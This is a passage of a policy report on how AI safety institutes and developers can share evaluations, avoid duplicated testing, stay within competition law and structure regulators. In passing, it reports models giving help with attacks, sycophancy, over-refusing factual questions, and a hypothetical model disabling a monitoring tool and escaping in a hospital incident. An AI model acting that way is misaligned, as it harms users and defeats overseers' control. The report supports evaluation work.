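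The work of writing a test is often easier to share than the work of running it. One group can write tasks that suit any model without seeing an unreleased one, and several bodies can then run them. Testers have less to share when they work by hand and adjust each prompt to what the model has just done.

### What institutes and companies have tried

#### Joint tests by government institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes has run joint tests since November 2024. It changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models on general knowledge and several languages, and checked whether it invented facts that weren't in a supplied text.

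Singapore led the second exercise, in early 2025, which covered two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime. They found that the models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and that the reliability of an AI judge compared with human reviewers also varied by language. An institute in Kenya therefore can't assume that a good result in English holds for Kiswahili, even for the same checkpoint.

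The third exercise, also in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the work on cybersecurity. The participants used tasks from public benchmarks to test open and closed models, and focused on how to run such tests rather than on which model did best.

These exercises used public tasks and models, so they exposed few secrets but didn't replace any institute's pre-release testing. They are more useful for preparing institutes to rely on each other's results. If two institutes run the same tasks on the same model and get different scores, they can find out how much of the difference comes from their methods.

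#### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach. In June and early July 2025, each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) covers Anthropic's half. An automated auditor, built on a version of Claude Opus 4, acted as the user and invented unusual situations from 250 starting prompts. The scores for cooperation with misuse came from roughly 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 also graded the conversations, usually with the tested model's identity hidden.

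Overall, o3 and o4-mini did as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with harmful requests, sometimes giving detailed help with planning attacks. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the questions on tests of factual accuracy, which avoided many false answers but made the models less useful.

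Neither half supports a precise ranking of the models. Both companies tested the models through a public API and relaxed some external safety filters, so the results don't show how ChatGPT or the Claude app behaves. Bowman and colleagues couldn't run tests that require access to a model's private reasoning, left out o3-pro because it didn't work with their software, and tested Claude without extended reasoning. OpenAI reused some attacks that people had developed against its own models, which may have made those attacks less effective against Claude.

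Even so, another body could rely on part of this work. A transcript of GPT-4.1 giving detailed help with an attack is enough to show that the model sometimes does so under those conditions. To rely on a figure for how often it does so, the body would also need the settings and the number of attempts.

The exercise also gives a rare view of how much two companies' tests overlap. OpenAI said that many of Anthropic's tests were close to its own research priorities, while others covered less familiar subjects, such as whether a model reports wrongdoing to outsiders. Because the companies designed their tests separately, each got a fairly independent check even on the subjects both covered.

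#### An agreement that apparently fell through

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed making their cross-testing arrangement legally binding. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that each company would have tested the other's commercial models and promised not to keep data from the tests. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese news item, adds that the draft excluded unreleased models. The companies could therefore have found problems in each other's models only after customers were already using them.

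Rai reported on 22 September that the talks were continuing. Two days later, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Both accounts trace back to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, whose headline also suggests that the talks were over. Ehsan, writing for investors, describes two possible obstacles. A tester could use the answers to train a cheaper imitation of its rival's model, and a rival's written warning could become evidence in court if the developer released the model anyway. Both are plausible reasons to hesitate, but there is no evidence that either ended the talks.

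#### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models and safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement is mainly a channel for warnings, so a developer couldn't use it to replace a full evaluation.

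The faulty test environment at Irregular, which affected four of these members, would have been a good occasion to use it. An early warning from one company could have led the others to check their connections. They may have warned each other privately before making the incidents public, so an analyst should ask the Forum when each company shared what it knew.

### Common formats for results

Developers report evaluations in system cards that differ in layout, terms and detail. Software can standardise part of this reporting. Inspect, for example, saves each run in a log with the model's name, the task, the settings, the transcripts and the scores, and any other institute with the program can open it. But the log can't record filters that the developer applied without telling the tester, and it wouldn't normally include who paid for the work, so someone has to add those facts.

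OpenAI concluded from the 2025 exercise that more standardised scaffolding, the software that connects a model to a test, would make later exchanges easier. It suggested that independent evaluators such as CAISI and UK AISI could help provide it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may also write common rules themselves. OpenAI confirmed their plan for a standards body in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes reports that the body would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but notes that its enforcement powers were still undefined. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic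 AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

A common format could do harm if it made weak measurements look comparable. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A form with a box for "refusal rate" would encourage testers to keep measuring it. It is safer to first standardise how tests are described, using the seven items above, and leave testers free to change the tests.

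### Three objections to sharing

#### Leaked tests lose their value

A model may do well on a test because it saw the questions during training. Suppose it can solve 40 percent of the questions unaided, and 30 percent of the questions have leaked into its training data with their answers. If it gets all the leaked questions right and solves 40 percent of the rest, it scores 58 percent (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4).

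The test's author can reduce this risk by sharing one set of questions and keeping an equally difficult set private. If a model scores 58 percent on the shared set and 40 percent on the private one, the author has good reason to suspect a leak. A second body gets the shared questions and can ask the author to run the private set. This takes more work than sharing everything, because someone has to write and maintain two sets.

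A leak can also help attackers, because a detailed method for getting a model to show a dangerous ability is partly a guide to misusing it. Keeping the test questions private doesn't solve this. An institute could publish the finding and share the method only with bodies that intend to repeat the test.

#### Secrets may cross borders

Every additional recipient increases the chance of a leak. A developer that fears its results will reach a foreign competitor may stop giving models to an institute that depends on its cooperation.

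Testers can often avoid transferring confidential information. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest special research connections and work at the developer's premises, which both let outsiders examine a model without taking a copy. Institutes can also wait until a model is released before sharing results, or share only a conclusion.

All of these precautions make a result harder to check. The draft OpenAI–Anthropic deal included a promise not to keep data, which might have left neither company with transcripts to show a third party. The developer could store the records and let an agreed reviewer read them there, but the reviewer would then depend on the developer to keep them complete.

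#### Everyone may miss the same thing

If every institute adopts the same tasks, a common-cause failure becomes more likely. Thurnherr recognises this risk and argues that some duplication is valuable in a young field. A shared research plan can also be hard to change once several institutes commit to it.

This is a strong argument against sharing a single set of tasks, but a weaker one against sharing a reporting format or the results of finished tests. Testers can keep much of their independence if each one writes its own tasks, runs them and records its conclusion before seeing anyone else's. They can then exchange results and investigate the differences. OpenAI and Anthropic did something close to this in 2025, when they exchanged findings shortly before publication to catch misunderstandings.

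When evaluators share software, a bug in it can affect all of them. Occasionally rerunning a few tasks in a different program would help reveal such a bug.

### What competition law allows

Developers compete with each other, so an agreement between them can break competition law even if its purpose is safety. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If rivals make an outright agreement to fix prices or limit output, courts usually condemn it without a detailed inquiry. They judge most other cooperation by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

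#### The request for a waiver

The dispute in 2026 began with proposals to slow AI development. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to coordinate the pace of its most advanced work. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, warns that courts could treat such a commitment as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. It says existing statutes, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offer only partial protection. That law gives rule-of-reason treatment to qualifying joint research and can reduce the damages participants face.

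Amodei suggested that the government consider an exemption for safety work, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thought no exemption was necessary. By 7 October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

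"Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. He meant that the leading companies might use safety rules to keep newcomers out. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said that AI was not exempt from existing laws, which she considered sufficient to deal with dangerous products.

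Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, also thought existing law could allow cooperation on safety, and offered to meet any leading developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who used to lead the division, argued that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

The officials were therefore sceptical mostly of the exemption, and they left considerable room for sharing tests. Miller, a lawyer, likewise concludes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver implies. OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested each other's models a year earlier.

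#### The 2014 policy on cyber threats

Woodward pointed to a policy that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in April 2014. The agencies explained that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing technical information about cyber threats if they designed the exchange properly. Companies could share, for example, signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. The agencies distinguished this technical information from information about prices, costs, customers, output or business plans.

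The commentary on Mondaq draws a close parallel between threat reports and information about AI incidents, model flaws, malicious uses and defensive techniques. Discussing a model's capabilities, investment in training or release timing is riskier, because a rival could use the information to plan its own products. Evaluation results can be of either kind. A jailbreak description resembles a threat report, while an unreleased model's coding scores show a rival what it will soon compete with.

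The agencies could issue similar guidance for AI, and Woodward's department was reportedly considering it. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies were also revising their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. Guidance and letters reduce the risk but don't remove it, because state authorities and private parties can still sue.

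In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of competition experts. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The Court rejected the society's defence that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, so a judge might not accept safety as a developer's reason for limiting competition. The panel was anonymous and chosen by a business lobby, so its balance of opinion is weak evidence of what competition lawyers in general believe.

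#### Article 101 in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states, including those that limit production or technical development. An agreement can be exempt if it meets four conditions: it improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only indispensable restrictions, and doesn't eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

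Exchanging test results could probably meet these conditions more easily than a joint slowdown, because it needs few restrictions on what each company does. The competition lawyer Stijn Huijts thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful, as long as they don't prevent other companies from entering the market or expanding. A required test that only three companies could afford would be a problem. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, has complained that the leading laboratories could use safety to set rules for everyone else.

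#### Test results and release dates

Suppose Larkspur, the invented company in the hospital incident, finds that its new model can switch off a monitoring tool that a rival also uses. Larkspur sends the rival a description of the flaw, the relevant transcripts and a fix. Each company then decides alone whether to postpone its next release. The 2014 policy describes similar exchanges.

If the two companies agree that neither will release a model before 1 June, they have made an agreement about output. It might be good for safety, but they would need legal advice, and perhaps a change in the law, before making it.

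Some cases fall in between. Larkspur might add to its warning that it has moved its launch from March to June. The rival doesn't need that date to fix the flaw and could use it to plan its own launch, so Larkspur should leave it out. A joint rule that no model may go on sale until it passes a certain test is harder to judge, because it affects release dates without setting them. The companies could lower the risk by publishing the test, letting smaller developers help write it, and leaving each company to decide what to do with its result.

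An independent evaluator that works with both companies can make the exchange even safer. If its contracts allow it to report shared flaws, it can warn the rival about the monitoring tool without revealing that Larkspur has an unreleased model.

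## Choosing between coordination and merger

An analyst who has found repetition that isn't worth keeping should start with the lightest remedy that would fix it, because light remedies are quicker to arrange and easier to undo. An evaluator can warn a rival developer about a shared flaw without anyone giving up work or power, but most remedies for repeated work require someone to give up some of one or the other.

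### Seven remedies, from lightest to heaviest

| Remedy | What it requires | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Tell each other | An agreement on what to share and a contact in each body | The bodies need separate results but would plan better if they knew each other's plans |
| Divide the work | A current list of planned work and an agreement on who does what | The bodies have similar skills and too little time to cover everything |
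| Name a lead body | Written roles and extra staff for the lead | Several bodies must act on one problem and nobody knows who goes first |
| Accept each other's results | Records good enough to check, and a rule change if a law says who must do the work | Two bodies need the answer to the same question |
| Use one reporting point | A shared form, secure software, staff to run it, and usually a rule change or statute | Several bodies need the same facts from the same company |
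| Merge | Performance data, money for the move, and a statute if a law created the bodies | The bodies do the same work for the same users, and a separate check adds little |
| Abolish | Evidence that nobody would lose a needed service, and often a statute | The need has gone, or other work already meets it |

The order is approximate. Two institutes can accept each other's test results under a simple agreement, but a regulator may need new legislation to accept another regulator's.

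If the British and American institutes both plan to run the same hacking problems on the same model, sharing their plans will reveal the repetition. They could then divide the work by risk, or name one institute to arrange access with the developer for both. If both need a result on hacking, one could accept the other's after rerunning a sample. The developer could also send its technical documents to one address shared by both institutes. The institutes cannot merge, because each answers to its own government.

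#### The remedies that GAO offers

GAO gives its analysts five options: better coordination, better measurement of performance, clearer roles in statutes or guidance, merger, and elimination. Its past reviews include an example of each, and some of the less drastic options proved harder than they sound.

In 2012 GAO reviewed 14 grant and loan programmes and three tax breaks that helped reduce diesel pollution. It asked the three agencies responsible to agree on a joint strategy and on ways to measure what the money achieved overall. Three years later, the agencies had taken some steps to coordinate but still had no broader strategy.

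The State Department reorganised its arms control bureaus, partly to remove overlap, but GAO still found overlap among them in 2009. Some employees said certain offices had too much work while others had too little. GAO attributed the problem partly to the department's manual, which gave no clear guidance on what each bureau did. The department added those roles to the manual in 2011. A team that merges two AI testing groups could make the same mistake if it draws a new organisation chart without deciding who tests what.

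Eliminating a tax credit for ethanol fuel worked well. A separate federal rule already required fuel suppliers to use enough biofuel to guarantee ethanol producers a market, so the credit paid for something that would happen anyway. Congress let it expire at the end of 2011, which reduced revenue losses by $4.5 billion in the next fiscal year and $6.1 billion in the one after. The same reasoning could justify abolishing an AI reporting duty, provided the same officials already receive the same facts under another duty.

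### What a merger could cost

Four of GAO's questions about the side effects of a remedy matter most for AI safety work:

- Would the change lose expertise that the bodies need?
- Would it leave less room for innovation and experiment?
- Would it remove protective redundancy?
- What would the change cost, and how much would it save?

The earlier example of AI testers illustrates the last two questions. Two testers together missed 11 percent of dangers, which leaves $5.5 million of the original $50 million expected loss. Their tests cost $2 million, so the total is $7.5 million per model.

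Suppose the two testers merge and run one test for $1 million. If the merged team misses 20 percent of dangers, as each tester did alone, the expected loss rises to $10 million and the total cost to $11 million. The merger saves $1 million in testing on each model but raises the total cost by $3.5 million. To cost less overall than the two separate teams, the merged team has to miss less than 13 percent of dangers.

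A merged team might lower the miss rate by combining its specialists. At a miss rate of 12 percent, the total cost would be $7 million, saving $0.5 million per model. If the team tests four models a year and the merger costs $6 million in new offices, software and lost working time, the merger would take three years to pay for itself. An analyst should therefore ask for evidence that the merged team would test better, since the saving on salaries and computing may be too small to justify the change.

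GAO's guide lists further questions for mergers, including how the new body would work with similar programmes outside it. Merging two American government testing teams, for example, would still leave Irregular, Apollo Research and METR outside the new body. Unless someone decided how the merged team would use those organisations' results, some of the repetition would continue.

A deadline can make any of these remedies easier to reconsider. Texas reviews more than 130 state agencies on a schedule and in most cases abolishes an agency unless the legislature votes to keep it. By the time of GAO's guide, the state had abolished 79 agencies since 1977, though it had transferred some functions of 42 of them to other agencies. GAO notes a concern that automatic expiry doesn't pick out the programmes most in need of review. For an agreement between two institutes, though, an expiry date after a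 year or two is easy to set and forces both to check whether the agreement still works.

### Four levels for the EU AI Office and UK AISI

The EU AI Office and UK AISI can't merge either, so they have to choose among the lighter remedies. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief from Oxford, sort the work the two bodies share into four levels:

- **Collaboration:** staff from both bodies work together on one problem.
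- **Coordination:** each body adapts its work to the other's, so that their results are compatible and they avoid needless repetition.
- **Communication:** the bodies inform each other, but neither expects the other to change its plans.
- **Separation:** each body works alone.

The choice depends heavily on secrecy. Separation is usually best for work on proprietary information or threats to national security. Where secrecy isn't a problem, collaboration suits urgent problems that neither body can solve alone, and coordination suits work where one body has a skill the other needs. Communication is enough when both would benefit from shared evidence but have no reason to combine their work. Separation is also sensible when the bodies have different priorities or working together would take more time than it saves.

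Thurnherr and colleagues make suggestions at all four levels for 14 of the 15 activities they list. The analyst therefore has to split an activity into parts before choosing a level for each.

#### Running evaluations

Suppose both bodies want to know whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Before release, the test may require confidential access to the model and secret information about pathogens, so the brief would have each body run its own test. They could still coordinate by agreeing on who tests which systems, and communicate by sharing tools. After release, their staff could run a joint test.

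Thurnherr and colleagues suggest dividing research on methods as well. UK AISI could develop new tests for the most advanced abilities, while the AI Office standardises tests and supports outside evaluators. They warn that specialisation works only if both bodies benefit. A test that reflects one government's political priorities may be useless to the other.

When the brief appeared in March 2025, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had done no technical evaluations. A joint test at that point would have relied mainly on British work. The AI Office has since gained powers to demand access, so it may now have more to offer. Each body should list its current staff and skills before the two agree how to divide the work.

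Keeping two bodies separate can also provide protective redundancy. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that both should interpret the same results independently when the methods are uncertain.

#### Reporting incidents

For incident reports, Thurnherr and colleagues think communication may be the best level of coordination. The AI Office investigates possible breaches of the law, while UK AISI only studies risks, and the two may define an incident differently. They could exchange reports along with a guide to their terms. The brief also lists options for closer coordination, such as compatible definitions or a common registry, and says the bodies should monitor highly sensitive incidents separately.

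After Larkspur's accident at the hospital, the AI Office receives the report and could tell UK AISI how the model escaped, so that British testers can look for the same behaviour in other models. It could leave out details of Larkspur's network that would help an attacker. Information might flow less easily in the other direction, because a developer that speaks frankly to UK AISI may become more guarded if the institute passes what it learns to a regulator that can fine the company.

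The four levels help start a discussion, but the brief doesn't estimate what any of them would cost or test whether they reduce repeated work. It recommends that officials and outside groups turn the ideas into more detailed plans.

### Three arrangements short of a merger

#### The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

The British regulators for competition, communications and data protection set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in July 2020, and the financial regulator became a full member in April 2021. The Forum has a small staff but can't make or enforce rules, so each regulator remains responsible for its own decisions. On the ladder, the Forum combines telling each other with dividing some of the work.

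In April 2024 the Forum opened a pilot service for businesses whose products raised questions for at least two of the regulators. A business could submit one question and receive one informal answer that the relevant regulators had agreed on. The service addressed the problem GAO found among makers of respirators and vegetable washes, who had to approach two agencies separately.

A House of Lords committee examined the Forum in December 2021. It supported closer cooperation but considered the voluntary arrangement too weak and recommended a statutory body that could direct the regulators when their decisions conflicted. Parliament had not created this body by the time of the Forum's 2025–26 work plan, although a 2024 act requires the competition regulator to consult the others before using some of its powers over digital markets. The committee relied on testimony, which is good evidence of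 where regulators disagree but doesn't measure how much repeated work the Forum prevents.

UK AISI isn't a member of the Forum, which can help regulators give consistent answers about AI products but doesn't decide who tests frontier models. A similar forum for AI safety would need to include the institute and outside evaluators, and to keep developers' secrets from regulators who might use them in a case.

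#### The EU's plan for a single entry point

A bank that loses customers' data in a hack may have to report the incident to both its financial supervisor and its data-protection authority. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for such reports. A company would file once, through a system run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the system would send the report to each authority. The authorities would keep their powers.

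The proposal covers reports under five laws on data protection, cybersecurity, financial services, digital identity and critical infrastructure, but not reports of serious incidents under the AI Act. It is separate from the EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act and can take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

A similar system for AI incidents could save Larkspur some work, because a shared form would need only seven fields instead of the 17 the company fills in now. But Larkspur would still have to work out which laws apply, and a single deadline wouldn't suit every recipient. Larkspur could submit the form in two parts, giving the four facts on the state forms by 4 March, when the New York and Illinois reports are due, and the rest of the European report by 6 March.

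The system should send each authority only the facts that its law requires. Otherwise, three American states would receive a root-cause analysis that they hadn't asked for and would have to protect. A single system is also an attractive target for hackers, and if it fails on the day of an incident, every authority loses its report. A telephone number for urgent cases would be an inexpensive backup.

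#### State laws that accept a federal rule

California's SB 53 lets the state rely on a federal incident-reporting rule without giving up its own law. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting requirements are at least as strict as California's. A developer that tells the Office it will follow the designated rule can meet its California reporting duty by complying with that rule. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California's law. The Office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

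New York and Illinois have similar clauses, so one good federal rule could replace three state filings. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October 2026 that Congress had not yet passed a federal AI law. The clauses can also cover rules that agencies make under existing laws, but a voluntary testing framework is unlikely to impose a strict enough reporting duty.

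These clauses are among the easiest remedies to reverse, because each state decides whether the federal rule is good enough and can later change that decision. Their main weakness is that three offices have to make the same decision separately. If only California designates the rule, Larkspur still has to file in New York and Illinois.

### Proposals for a central body

Many people in the industry want more than coordination. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis broadly agreed on outside testing before release and on one governing system instead of separate state or national rules. They would still have to settle who runs that system, who pays for it, and what the existing bodies stop doing.

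#### An industry-funded regulator

The best-known plan is Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026. It calls for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms. According to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, the federal government would oversee the body and the industry would provide most of its funding. Before release, developers would submit models for up to 30 days of review for risks such as hacking, biological weapons and attempts to bypass safeguards. The tests would change every quarter, and models from start-ups and universities would be exempt unless they reached the frontier.

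Review would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of release in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

*Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* (Peers) lists Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the supporters. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. They have a different objection, that an AI version of FINRA would have much less authority without a similar law and agency. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Ramzanali and Lenhart also cite the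 campaign group Better Markets, which sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support.

The body would review the companies that fund it, so its independence would depend on who appoints its leaders and whether a developer can threaten to withhold money. FINRA's example is a reason to require government supervision from the start. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google planned to launch would lack this supervision.

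Hassabis's plan might not reduce repeated testing. CAISI already tests models before release for some of the same risks. If CAISI continues while the new body runs its own tests, developers will have one more tester to work with. That may be good for safety, but anyone who presents the plan as a way to simplify testing should say which existing tests would end.

#### A new American agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart would rather have Congress create an expert agency responsible for safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They argue that the government has accumulated "regulatory debt" by stretching old laws to cover new technology. One of their examples is the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic in June, which ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind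 of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary statutes and rule-making.

A single agency could weigh a rule's effects on both safety and competition. For example, requiring every model to pass an expensive test might improve safety but drive small developers out of the market. However, if the new agency took over work from the Federal Trade Commission or CAISI, it could lose experienced staff during the move, and if it took over none, it would add another overlap.

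Some lawmakers have proposed a cabinet-level department for AI, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Past attempts to reorganise agencies have had mixed success. GAO's guide records that Congress approved ten reorganisation plans from President Carter under a 1977 law, including one that created the Federal Emergency Management Agency. In 2012 President Obama asked for authority to reorganise agencies and planned to merge six business and trade bodies, but Congress had not acted three years later. GAO concludes that reorganisation works only when Congress and the president agree on its aims.

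#### A statutory role for UK AISI

Britain already has much of the expertise, and the debate is about its legal basis. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the current rules "patchy and confused". Mondaq reports that the committee wants a new AI law, a statutory basis for UK AISI and an independent oversight body. OpenAI has also suggested replacing Britain's sector-by-sector approach with AI-specific rules that give UK AISI a central role.

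A legal power to demand models would solve the problem Mythos 5.1 exposed, since the institute wouldn't depend on a developer's goodwill. It might also make developers more cautious about volunteering information. Parliament could reduce that risk by giving the institute access to models but leaving fines to the oversight body. The law would then have to specify whether the oversight body may run its own tests or must use the institute's. Otherwise, Britain could end up with two government testers.

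The UK government had hinted at an AI bill for some time but had published no consultation by mid-September 2026. Meanwhile, UK AISI can use any remedy that needs only an agreement, such as dividing tests with CAISI.

#### Federal law in place of state rules

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. If the federal law is a ceiling, states cannot add requirements to it, so companies have one set of rules. If it is a floor, it overrides weaker state laws but leaves stronger ones in force.

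In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. It would also have written existing federal programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter later that month against a three-year freeze. They feared that technology companies would use the freeze in court to attack state laws.

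The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers would have to publish risk frameworks, hire independent auditors and report incidents, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate other areas, including the deployment and use of AI, the protection of minors and their own purchasing (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

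On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that changes section 9(b) from a ceiling to a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text wasn't yet public. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before a new one takes office in January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The change could affect how many reports Larkspur has to file. Suppose the federal law requires an incident report within 72 hours. Under a ceiling, Larkspur files one American report. Under a floor, the federal law replaces California's 15-day rule, but New York and Illinois also use 72 hours, so someone has to decide whether their laws are "more protective" in other respects. Depending on the answer, Larkspur could have to file one, two or three reports. If the federal deadline were 15 days, a ceiling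 would give officials in New York and Illinois 12 fewer days to respond, while a floor would keep their 72-hour deadlines.

Industry groups want a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argued on a December panel that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small companies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate is therefore of little use for measuring the cost of repeated paperwork. It also covers state AI laws of all kinds, only a handful of which regulate frontier developers.

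Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said on the same panel that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to learn from. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and thought courts could resolve direct conflicts under ordinary rules.

Illinois is a good test of the argument about experiments. CSIS found that legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from the California and New York bills before they became law, but Illinois kept it, and its audit requirement starts in 2028. A federal ceiling on audit rules in 2027 would end the experiment before anyone had completed an audit under the Illinois rule. The FRONTIER Act would require its own audits, so independent checking would continue, but nobody could compare two versions of the rule.

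Anthropic's draft bill, made public in October 2026, would go further in concentrating power. CNA reports that the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model, and no other federal body could suspend one. To be suspended, a model would have to pose an imminent risk of harm on roughly the scale that the state laws call catastrophic. The bill would also override certain state laws. Mother Jones criticised it for giving a single agency control of regulation and potentially blocking stronger state laws.

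There is a reasonable case for limiting the government's power to stop a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found Anthropic's bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rule-making and emergency shutdowns, but noted that a president who disliked one company could abuse those powers. The blogger thezvi quotes him in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* and judges the bill more harshly. Requiring a judge's approval protects against abuse, but barring every other agency from acting removes any backup if the Commerce Department overlooks a danger or declines to act.

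Anthropic has promised changes to its draft AI bill. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a company's ability to shut down its models. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions a rival Senate draft by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz.

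The administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the Commission has the power to override state law. Broadband Breakfast reported in November that no court had yet ruled on the question in Colorado, which had rewritten its law first. Until a court or Congress settles the question, a developer would be unwise to stop filing state reports.

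| Proposal | Repetition it could remove | Biggest trade-off | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-funded regulator | Separate pre-release tests, if other testers stop | Dependence on the companies under review | Proposal |
| New American agency | Separate work on safety, competition and data | Lost expertise and years of disruption | Proposal |
| Statutory UK AISI | Negotiations with each developer over access | Less voluntary sharing | Committee recommendation; no government consultation by September |
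| Federal ceiling | State reports, frameworks and audits | Fewer experiments and no stronger state rules | In the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July |
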